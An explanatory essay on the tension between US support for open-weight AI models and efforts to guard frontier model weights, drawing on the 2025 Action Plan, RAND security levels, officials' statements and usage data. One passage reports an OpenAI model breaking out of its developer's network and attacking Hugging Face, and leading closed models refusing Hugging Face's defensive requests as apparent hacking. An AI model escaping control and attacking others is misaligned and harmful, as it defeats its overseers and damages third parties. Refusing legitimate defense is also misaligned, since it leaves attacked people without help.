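# US support for open-weight AI models and the security of frontier model weights

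## Model weights and the two aims of the 2025 AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, is the second Trump administration's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence. It contains more than ninety recommendations, and two of its sections concern who may hold a copy of an AI model. In one, the administration promises a "supportive environment" for companies that publish their models for anyone to download, and in the other it promises to help American AI companies protect their work from hackers and disloyal insiders. These promises appear to conflict, because a model that anyone can download doesn't need protection from theft. Whether they do conflict depends partly on whether the protection is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading or to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

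### Weights, theft and publication

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. The numbers this training produces are the model's weights. They determine nearly everything the model can do, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or alter it with further training.

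A thief has good reason to target a model's weights first, because anyone who copies them avoids the work and expense of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, describes what it takes to train a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training requires thousands of years of processor time, spread over many chips, along with vast amounts of data and considerable unpublished know-how. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The thief would still need chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, which may be possible to work out from the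 weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from RAND, compared stolen weights with stolen research methods. A method is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but it can then improve every later model. Weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research, but only that of one model, which newer ones will overtake.

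The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface, which lets customers' software query the model. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer. It can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machines.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Its training data and code may remain private. Developers of "open-source" models, in the strict sense, share those too, but the White House uses the two terms side by side and treats them alike.

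Distillation falls between buying access to a model and stealing its weights. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability without any access to its weights. RAND includes distillation among the 38 attack methods it catalogued. It complicates protection because even a company that fully secures its weights can lose part of their value through the interface it sells.

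Anyone who downloads published weights gets a working copy of the model that they can change and use without supervision, just as a thief would. Publication differs from theft in that the developer consents to it and it reaches everyone at once, including a thief's rivals, whereas a thief is usually one party with every reason to keep the weights private. Nobody can undo either act. RAND cited the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of them had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control.

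Whether publishing a model's weights is worse than having them stolen depends on the harm. People who fear that a model could help someone build biological weapons should worry more about publication, because it gives more people access to the model. Theft should matter more to those who fear that American companies will lose their investment to Chinese competitors. The competitors get the model free either way, but a company that publishes has chosen to and presumably expects something in return. Much of the argument about American policy comes from disagreement over which of these harms is the greater concern.

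### How secure the guarded models are

Lab security usually means the measures that protect an AI developer's weights, methods and systems from outside attackers and insiders. RAND graded it on five levels, each defined by the attacker it would probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the size and budget of each kind of attack. Security level 1 (SL1) stops an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 stops a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 stops a criminal group of about ten professionals with several months and $1 million, as well as insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading intelligence services, which take around a hundred people, a year and $10 million. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred of these a year. SL5 would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which take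 a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND's benchmark for SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight, with the weights on a network isolated from the outside world except where the company needs them to serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies do not disclose which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. If that guess is about right, a determined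 state could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

Both RAND and the speaker excluded open models at the start. The speaker called them "a whole other situation", and RAND reasoned that once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The security levels therefore apply only after somebody has decided to keep a model's weights secret. RAND's only guidance on that decision was that it should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. One might look to a national AI strategy for further guidance.

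### What the plan offers open models

The plan discusses open models early, under the first of its three "pillars", which concerns innovation. The White House describes these models as free "for anyone in the world to download and modify" and gives three practical reasons to want them (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside vendor. Academics need a model's weights, and often its training data, to run rigorous experiments.

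The fourth reason is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". The White House therefore argues that America needs "leading open models founded on American values", but it does not explain how those values would survive changes to a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that they cannot reliably survive, because anyone who downloads a model can change it as they see fit. The objection seems right for a determined user, but it matters less for the many users who will run a model more or less as it came, and they would be most of the users of a global standard.

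Whether to release a model remains "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's part is to create favorable conditions, through five recommended actions:

- Improve the market for computing power, so that startups and academics can rent large amounts without signing long contracts with the big cloud companies. The models here are the spot and forward markets for commodities.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a federal program known as NAIRR.
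- Build a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation for NAIRR.
- Publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
- Have the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, bring interested parties together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

Only the last of these mentions open models. The other four would help a startup or a university laboratory whether or not it released its weights. The section contains no subsidy for releasing a model, no target for how capable open models should be, and no pressure on companies that keep their best models closed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, welcomed the section in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, published the day the section appeared. Lambert saw its value mainly as a signal, since the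 executive branch has few ways to move money or make rules, and read the sentence about developers as a promise that the government would not interfere. Mowshowitz doubted even the NTIA item, arguing that most small businesses would do better with closed models and that a business used to open ones might later switch to a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or Kimi.

The government encourages private companies to publish their model weights, and gives national strategy as one of the reasons. Describing the policy as "giving weights away" slightly overstates the government's role, because it holds no frontier weights of its own.

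### What the plan offers by way of protection

The section "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", under the same pillar, is much shorter, with two sentences and one recommended action. The government must work with industry to "balance the dissemination of cutting-edge AI technologies with national security concerns" and must address risks to American AI companies' talent, intellectual property and systems. The recommended action is for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, to help leading developers protect themselves against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others".

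The administration comes closest to admitting a trade-off when it uses the word "dissemination." The word could cover publishing weights, but it could equally cover selling chips abroad or publishing research, and the recommended action that follows deals only with keeping intruders out.

The plan's introduction, which appears in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition from a Washington think tank, also includes a commitment to prevent advanced technologies from "being misused or stolen by malicious actors". This combines two separate concerns, misuse and theft. The third pillar, on international policy, opens with the aim of turning America's lead into a lasting alliance while "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". That aim is hard to reconcile with the definition of open models as free to anyone in the world, presumably including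 adversaries, because an adversary that downloads an American open model is free-riding.

The measures under that pillar, however, deal mostly with hardware: tracking advanced chips and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. One recommendation does favor joint controls with allies on "the AI tech stack", which the White House defines a few paragraphs earlier as including models. That leaves room for controls on models, but the White House did not specify any.

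The same pillar has a section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. In it, the administration accepts that the most powerful systems may soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to test for these dangers in partnership with the developers. The administration reasons that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models show what adversaries will soon have. This is a sound argument for testing but a weaker one for guarding weights, because it assumes adversaries will soon reach the same capabilities anyway.

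The plan's strictest security language covers data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, which "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's description of SL5. The plan sets this requirement because AI will handle some of the government's most sensitive data, and it recommends new technical standards and wider use of classified computing. The section does not cover companies training frontier models in commercial data centers, although the standards might eventually be applied to them.

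### What the text leaves out

The protection section never mentions weights. The word appears only in the plan's section on open models, which treats weights as something academics need access to. This omission is probably the least important. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read the protection section as covering weights. His *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) praises the emphasis on security at frontier labs because those labs cannot currently protect their "model weights and algorithmic secrets" from China. Weights are the most valuable thing a hacker could steal in one piece, so it would be odd if a policy of protecting AI innovations from hackers did not cover them.

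The lack of any threshold is more serious. The plan names no level of capability above which the government would prefer a model to stay closed, and it leaves the release decision to the developer without exception. If CAISI tested a model and found that it would give an amateur real help in making a nerve agent, and the developer meant to publish the weights the following week, the plan contains no instruction for either of them. The law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though it thought CAISI's findings might prompt regulation later. For now, the government could respond to such a finding only with persuasion and whatever powers it already had.

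The administration wants some of America's leading models to be public and also worries about theft, but the plan covers these aims in separate sections that do not refer to each other. One sentence could have connected them, for instance by limiting support for open release to models below the frontier. The administration may have thought this too obvious to write down, or it may not have agreed on it.

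### How the first readers took it

Few of the first commentators treated the two sections as a pair. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* reported that advocates of open models celebrated the plan and that some AI safety advocates gave it qualified support. Each group found passages it liked, which was easier because the plan does not connect the two sections.

Those who saw a tension described it differently. A ZDNET article, *Trump's AI plan says a lot about open source* (2025), called it a "contradiction" to want "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance while encouraging companies to give their models to the world. The two goals conflict if dominance means having what others lack, but not if it means that everyone else builds on American models, which is how officials often define winning. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing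 despite China concerns* (2025) described a tension within the administration, some of whose members worried that China was profiting from knowledge that Americans shared. They had a basis for this worry, since earlier reports said that Chinese researchers had built military applications on Llama, Meta's open model.

Both aims appear in Brandt, Duffy and Doshi's *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, a set of seven short commentaries by fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. Jessica Brandt wrote that spending billions on data centers and tightening chip controls would achieve little if Beijing could "simply steal the latest trained models". Brandt also asked what would happen when an evaluation found that a model had crossed a threshold of danger, and who would decide. Sebastian Mallaby concluded that the administration was knowingly accepting extra risk from open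 models, including the risk that bad actors would use them to build weapons, in exchange for faster adoption and a better position against China. Neither addressed the other's point. A third contributor, Michael Horowitz, called the plan "a tale of two impulses", but was referring to good proposals that might fail for lack of money or because of the administration's other priorities.

Mowshowitz came closest to noticing the gap in the text. He remarked that the protection section passes over some risks with "implications elsewhere in the document", but he did not name them. Other readers found a similar tension in the policy on chips. Just Security pointed out that the administration had approved sales of an advanced Nvidia chip to China a week before publishing a plan that describes denying adversaries such chips as a matter of national security.

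In *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the R Street Institute treated the two aims as compatible. It called open models "national security imperatives" and praised the plan for making cybersecurity a foundation of the whole effort, arguing that innovation and security support each other. That is plausible for most models and most security measures. However, R Street did not consider a model whose publication would make the country less safe, which is the only case where the two aims must conflict.

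In comments published in the CNAS edition, Caleb Withers noted that a 2024 NTIA report had declined to rule out future restrictions on open weights, a position he thought "arguably not precluded" by the plan. Chinese open models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use, and Withers agreed that correcting this should come first. On this account, the two aims do not conflict yet, and the government can still change course when they do. But Withers inferred that freedom from the administration's silence. The plan's text leaves the decision to release weights to the developer, without a time limit or conditions.

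Readers also disagreed about how new the policy was. The analyst Martin Chorzempa, quoted in WorldECR (2025) that August, saw a sharp contrast with the Biden years, which had leaned toward worldwide restrictions and closed models. Mallaby thought the Biden administration had avoided the question of open models and left it to its successor. The new plan partly answers that question by calling for American companies to publish strong models and for the government to help guard what they have built. But it contains no rule for deciding which weights to publish and which to guard, and it doesn't state what the guarding is meant to prevent. It remains an open question whether one policy can coherently support both giving weights away and guarding them.

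## The view that the aim is market share

The two policies are consistent if both are meant to increase the American share of the world AI market and have little to do with keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. On this view, the government wants American models published so that the rest of the world will build on them, and American laboratories guarded so that Chinese companies can't copy the laboratories' products. Much of the evidence comes from the officials who shaped the plan, who were quite open about this aim.

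### How officials define winning

Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, was the senior White House policy adviser on AI until the summer of 2026 and did much of the work on the Action Plan. In September 2025 an interviewer asked him what winning the race with China would mean. He replied that the race was over the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, that the goal was for most of the world to use the American stack, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens that models process, which is hard to do for Chinese systems. At another event that week, he said the world should use American chips and models, not "Chinese models or Chinese chips", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

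David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, defined winning in terms of market share at an Amazon Web Services conference in June 2025. If American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global computing power in five years, he said, "that means that we won", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Sacks complained that Washington's instinct was to restrict technology and that officials had treated "diffusion" as a dirty word, when it is how technology companies win.

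Sacks's measure and Krishnan's can give different results. If most of the world ran Chinese models on American chips in 2030, the US could be winning by Sacks's measure but would have lost a layer of the stack by Krishnan's. This scenario is plausible. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, developers design most Chinese models to run on chips from the American company Nvidia, although some have begun adapting them to Chinese chips and the long-term plan is to export the two together. For now, a free Chinese model may well help sell American hardware.

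The chip trade is also where the market-share rationale departs most visibly from nonproliferation. Krishnan defended sales of older Nvidia chips to China by arguing that they take revenue from Huawei, the leading Chinese rival, and so slow its progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also argued from market share when he objected at the same event that the chips would help Chinese developers improve their models and so cost America share elsewhere in the stack. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) inferred that Krishnan's metric favors sales everywhere, including in China. Krishnan did accept a limit, since the government was holding back the best chips and restricting the quantity of the rest. But someone whose main concern was nonproliferation would have started with what the chips would let the buyer do.

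### Why market share is supposed to bring security

Krishnan described the goal as a matter of national security as well as economic dominance. Officials and their industry allies have offered several reasons to think that national security follows from economic dominance.

Sacks wanted American technology to "become the standard". Once developers have built their software and habits around one family of models, later products tend to fit it, and its supplier can influence what comes next. A related reason to seek market share is that a country that can't get American AI may buy it from China, which would then have leverage over that country. Krishnan recalled that at a Paris summit in early 2025, ambassadors from allied countries were angry that the Biden administration's rules denied them technology an American teenager could get. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers,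 not partners* (2025) described the same arrangement from the customer's side, as a proposal to tie partners into "dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office had done. Partners would build on American AI and then find it hard to leave.

Others stress what the models tell people. a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), from the venture capital firm where Krishnan was a partner, presents co-founder Ben Horowitz's argument that weights carry "encoded values". Horowitz argues that these values will shape how billions of devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the policy it recommends, but the factual core of the argument is sound. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models have some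 political discipline built into their weights at release.

Finally, sales pay for research. This was Krishnan's reason for wanting to take customers from Huawei, though Axios noted that the administration undercut it by demanding a share of Nvidia's sales to China. This reason fits open models worst, because developers give them away. Open models could still help fund research indirectly, by increasing sales of the chips and cloud services they run on or by keeping customers from a Chinese competitor. Krishnan gave a version of the second explanation in a July 2026 interview for Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*. He said that many companies want a frontier model only for the tasks that need one, and otherwise want something cheaper that they can control and customize. If no American company supplies it, he argued, a Chinese one will.

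These reasons all concern whose technology the world uses, and most would apply equally well to ordinary software such as a spreadsheet program. The nonproliferation rationale is based instead on what a technology lets its users do. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would be just as dangerous if it were American, so the officials' case could be entirely right without addressing that danger.

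### From open weights to a motive

Several critics have questioned the motives behind the race. Chatham House called the plan's turn to open models a surprise move with "an unsurprising motive", which was to get other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) observed that talk of beating China came largely from the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies used the idea of a race to advance a broad agenda, including lighter regulation, though it grants that some advocates are sincere. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that there is a race, or that one would be worth running.

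None of these critics quite argues that support for open weights proves the government isn't pursuing nonproliferation. The argument is tempting, though, and it is easier to assess when written out. The following is a reconstruction:

1. A government bent on nonproliferation would oppose the publication of dangerous weights by anyone, including its own companies.
2. The US government encourages American companies to publish weights.
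3. Therefore its aim is not nonproliferation.

The conclusion follows only if some of the models the government wants published are dangerous, because the first premise is about dangerous weights and the second is about weights in general. Sacks seems to have thought of open models as a cheaper and somewhat weaker product. In an August 2025 post, quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he said they offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. If the dangerous abilities all lie in the 10–20% that open models lack, a government can encourage open models and still oppose proliferation.

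The strength of that defense depends on how far open models lag, and Krishnan's more recent remarks weaken it. In the July 2026 interview, Krishnan called America's lead over China small and the best open models "very, very close to the frontier." Krishnan also thought that a few frontier models were capable enough at hacking to need government scrutiny. It is hard to hold the last two views without worrying about at least some open models.

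The first premise can also fail because of what other countries do. If Chinese developers have already published a model of a given ability, an equally capable American one adds little danger. Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) reports a similar argument from Sacks, that limits on open models would not prevent China from building "the Next Kimi", a reference to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Even a committed opponent of proliferation might accept the argument for models up to Kimi's level, but it gives no reason to publish anything stronger, and the Action Plan sets no limit on the capability of the models it supports.

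The second premise is true, although the encouragement has consisted mostly of words.

The biggest problem with this view is that a government can have more than one aim. In 2026 the administration intervened to slow the release of some models with advanced hacking abilities. Krishnan, by then a private citizen, denied that this was a reversal: "Two things can be true at the exact same time." The administration wanted little red tape, but it also wanted time to protect banks, power plants and water systems from attackers, whether a foreign state or a 17-year-old in Eastern Europe. This is a mild form of the worry behind the nonproliferation rationale, that a capability is dangerous whoever holds it. Krishnan described a voluntary review of very few models, in which the people protecting the country's systems would see a model "maybe a few days" before the country's enemies did. Such a head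 start would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

The more modest claim that the administration has not put nonproliferation first still holds, and officials have more or less said so. Sacks told the June 2025 conference that the government must balance security against market share, and Krishnan later faulted the Biden administration for a policy "purely focused on existential risks". Both men were addressing audiences that probably liked to hear this, and they may have put it more strongly than they would have in a classified briefing. Even so, their statements are better evidence of their priorities than the open-model section of the plan.

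### America's share so far

Krishnan proposed counting tokens. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories through a single interface, publishes such a count. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026.

Chinese models appear to account for most of that growth. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, including 111 trillion for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American models. The two national totals seem to include only the nine most popular models, which leaves about 80 trillion tokens unassigned. Even if American models had processed all of those, Chinese models would still have been ahead. A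 year earlier, only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

Closed models, most of the leading ones American, still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Given the token shares, customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. The growth of agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and reread their own work, partly explains the difference. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November, and a developer running one has good reason to choose a cheap model. Yicai Global acknowledged that Chinese companies have had trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue.

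Whether America is winning therefore depends on why market share matters. If the aim is to fund research, revenue is the right measure, and American companies seem to be doing well. If the aim is to set standards and influence what people read, usage is closer to the right measure, and American companies are well behind on this platform.

OpenRouter's figures are not representative of worldwide AI use. They exclude model developers' own interfaces, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps such as ChatGPT, where American companies do much of their business. They also exclude models that people run on their own machines, which must account for a good deal of open-model use. Developers who sign up for a service that makes it easy to switch models are probably also more sensitive to price than most.

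Scientific papers offer a separate check. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers for the names of language models and trained classifiers to tell whether the authors had used a model or only mentioned it. About 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 had used one. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single model family, because authors who compare many models aren't really choosing between them. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family, and 61% of those selections were Chinese, mostly Alibaba's Qwen. So Chinese open models accounted for about 27% of single-family papers, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT family, which was down from 81% in 2023.

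Researchers in China account for much of the 61% figure. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China the chance was 9%, and their authors were twice as likely to choose an open model from outside China. Country data were available for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, which leaves a large gap in this comparison. Dunivin also couldn't tell why researchers chose the models they did, and published papers lag behind current practice.

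In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, which seems inconsistent with Dunivin's finding. The results may differ because Dunivin counted only reported use, while Jin and colleagues also traced references to models. They also found that American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that companies use these models more than they are willing to disclose, which would make China's commercial share look smaller than it is.

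American open models do not appear to have recovered much ground since the Action Plan in either set of figures. In Dunivin's single-family papers, the share using Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, released two weeks after the plan, was at 0.7%, though Dunivin expects it to rise. Krishnan judged in July 2026 that American open models were near the Chinese ones but probably not ahead. When asked in the same interview whether America was really winning, Krishnan pointed to the models the interviewer used every day and to the market value of American AI companies. Both are reasonable signs of strength, but neither measures how much of the world uses the American stack.

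### What a free download buys

The market-share rationale also assumes that a country gains influence when foreigners use its models. Such influence is more plausible with chips and closed models than with open weights. A supplier can refuse to sell more chips or close a customer's account, but it cannot take back weights that a user has already downloaded.

One of Krishnan's own stories shows the difficulty. Krishnan said that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to defend itself with the leading closed models, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking. It then used a Chinese open model, which worked. Krishnan called this "not a good situation" and would have preferred an American open model. That is a fair complaint about American products, but it is hard to see what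 leverage China acquired. The Chinese developer had no control over whether Hugging Face used the model, and Hugging Face could have used it in the same way if Beijing had objected.

Another awkward example for this view is Tenet, an AI model for lawyers that the American company Harvey built by training Kimi K3 on legal data. In August 2026, Sacks cited Tenet to show the value of open models, praising it as proof that "American companies are building world-class specialized models". On Krishnan's metric, Tenet would presumably count as a Chinese gain in the model layer, yet Sacks counted it as an American success and may well have been right. Harvey owns the product and can keep its copy of Kimi for as long as it likes. It depends on Moonshot only if it wants the next version of Kimi, and even then it could start again from a different model.

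Switching models takes some work for a company like Harvey and very little for a developer who reaches models through OpenRouter. Chinese models went from one place in OpenRouter's top nine to six within a year, so their users can't have been very tied to what they used before, and they may not be very tied to DeepSeek now. That makes Chatham House's comparison with Microsoft Office look doubtful for models, though it may hold for a full package of chips, cloud services and software.

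Download counts are even weaker evidence. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites more than 700 million downloads of Qwen as a sign of China's lead, but one developer can download a model many times and never use it.

Some influence remains, since an unmodified model keeps its developer's choices about what to say on Taiwan or Tiananmen. Webster writes that open release also brings China goodwill, customers for its cloud services, and investment and talent for its startups, and that it puts pressure on American companies' prices. Dunivin adds that as scientists move from GPT to Qwen, their dependence is "distributed rather than dissolved". These advantages are modest, and a rival with a better free model could take most of them away. The belief that market share brings security is therefore a better argument for exporting chips and selling access to models than for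 publishing weights. The strongest form of the argument for publishing weights is defensive, that an American open model may be worth having mainly because it keeps customers from choosing a Chinese one.

### If China publishes less

A defensive argument depends on what the other side does, and China's commitment to open weights is less settled than its recent releases suggest. Jin and colleagues trace part of that commitment to American export controls. A country that fears losing access to foreign technology has reason to favor models that anyone can run and improve locally. They found that developers made more copies of Chinese language-model projects to work on around major American policy announcements, and that the increase was about twelve times as large as for American projects. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

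In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai calling for more open-source development and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had already met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about options for curbing foreign access to their best models, up to a ban on publishing them.

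On October 16 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, says the narrower set of outright bans includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. The draft would give officials a way to restrict Chinese open releases, but it would not end them.

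Beijing's behavior is another reason to distrust inferences about a government's motive from its support for open weights. The Chinese government encouraged companies to publish their best models while discussing how to keep some of those models in China. Until October, a critic could have applied the same three-step argument to that encouragement and concluded that the government didn't care where the models' capabilities went.

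If China does publish less, some of the original reasons for the American case will grow stronger and others weaker. Startups, universities and businesses with sensitive data would still want models they can run themselves, and with fewer Chinese ones available they would need American ones more. The defensive argument would lose much of its urgency, because an American company could sell access to a closed model without a free Chinese competitor undercutting it. Sacks's point about the next Kimi would also weaken, because an American release that went beyond anything China had published would add more danger than one that only matched it.

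If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the American response could be better evidence of motive than the Action Plan is. A government that mainly wanted market share could lose interest in open weights once closed models were winning the same customers, or it could promote American open models in the markets the Chinese ones had left. A government that mainly feared proliferation would propose a limit on what anyone may publish, since the usual objection, that China will publish it anyway, would no longer apply.

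## The view that open models and guarded frontier weights fit together

The two-tier view holds that a government can encourage the publication of most models and still want the few most capable ones guarded, because the two policies apply to different models. The view does not depend on the administration's real motives, since someone who cared only about market share or only about keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading could accept it. It also has a legal precedent. For 22 months, American export regulations restricted the weights of the strongest closed models and exempted those of every published model, although the Commerce Department never enforced the regulations.

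### Why there may be no contradiction

The simplest defense of the two policies is that owners decide what to release, and a company that gives away one product hasn't agreed to let anyone take the others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this point about Chinese models when he warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", as quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). A company can also have a good business reason to publish one model and guard another. *Open Models, Closed Minds* describes the familiar strategy of making one product cheap or free to increase demand for another that the company sells. OpenAI's decision to release GPT-OSS but keep its strongest models closed fits that pattern.

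An owner's consent to publishing a model's weights is enough only if the owner is the one who stands to lose. If the model could help someone attack a water system, the people who drink the water haven't consented to that risk. The defense of this view therefore also depends on how capable the published models are.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model well behind the best public ones adds little, but one with a capability that no public model has may add a lot. Most people who need weights also don't need a frontier model. Another article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch, and will adapt open ones to local languages and legal systems. For example, a ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language needs weights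 it can alter, but it probably doesn't need the most advanced hacking capabilities.

Truth on the Market applies similar reasoning to revenue, arguing that if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities, free substitutes pose little threat to the companies selling those capabilities. Most spending on OpenRouter still goes to closed models, which suggests that this is roughly what has happened so far.

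Finally, security protects more than weights. A company that published every model it finished would still need to protect its training methods and its unfinished models, perhaps including some it had tested and decided not to release. It would also need to keep intruders from tampering with a model before publication, since everyone who downloaded the model would get the altered version. The Action Plan's protection section, which never mentions weights, fits this reading well.

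Published weights can reveal a model's architecture, and anyone may train other models on an open model's outputs without fear that the developer will cut off access. Even so, a company can publish a model and keep secret most of what it knows about making the next one.

The two-tier view must rest mainly on the argument about capability, because only that argument explains why publication could be harmless to people other than the developer. The view therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which can change from one release to the next.

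### From monitoring to licensing

The Biden administration considered restricting open weights before it restricted closed ones. In July 2024, NTIA, the agency that the Action Plan would later ask to promote open models, published a report on models with widely available weights. In the chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA wrote that the government could restrict publication, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA favored monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being.

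In its chapter, NTIA cautioned that restrictions would hamper safety research, might push talent and investment abroad, and would leave the risks in place if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters also thought that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. But NTIA also warned that promoting openness could put a model that created new biological or cyber threats in the hands of everyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists". A year later the Action Plan shifted to promoting openness, while keeping some of the monitoring through CAISI's tests.

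In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips. The bureau also kept NTIA's position on published model weights and added a control on unpublished ones, under entry 4E091 of the list of controlled exports.

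### What the diffusion rule controlled

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security used computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Its technical notes show how to count operations for a simple network. For each item of training data, each weight takes two operations to produce an output and four more to correct the error. At six operations per weight for each token, a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

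A company needed a license to send such weights to any country. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), an exception covered recipients headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Recipients headquartered elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. The control also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict access through an app or a programming interface, so customers anywhere could still use a model whose weights stayed in the United States.

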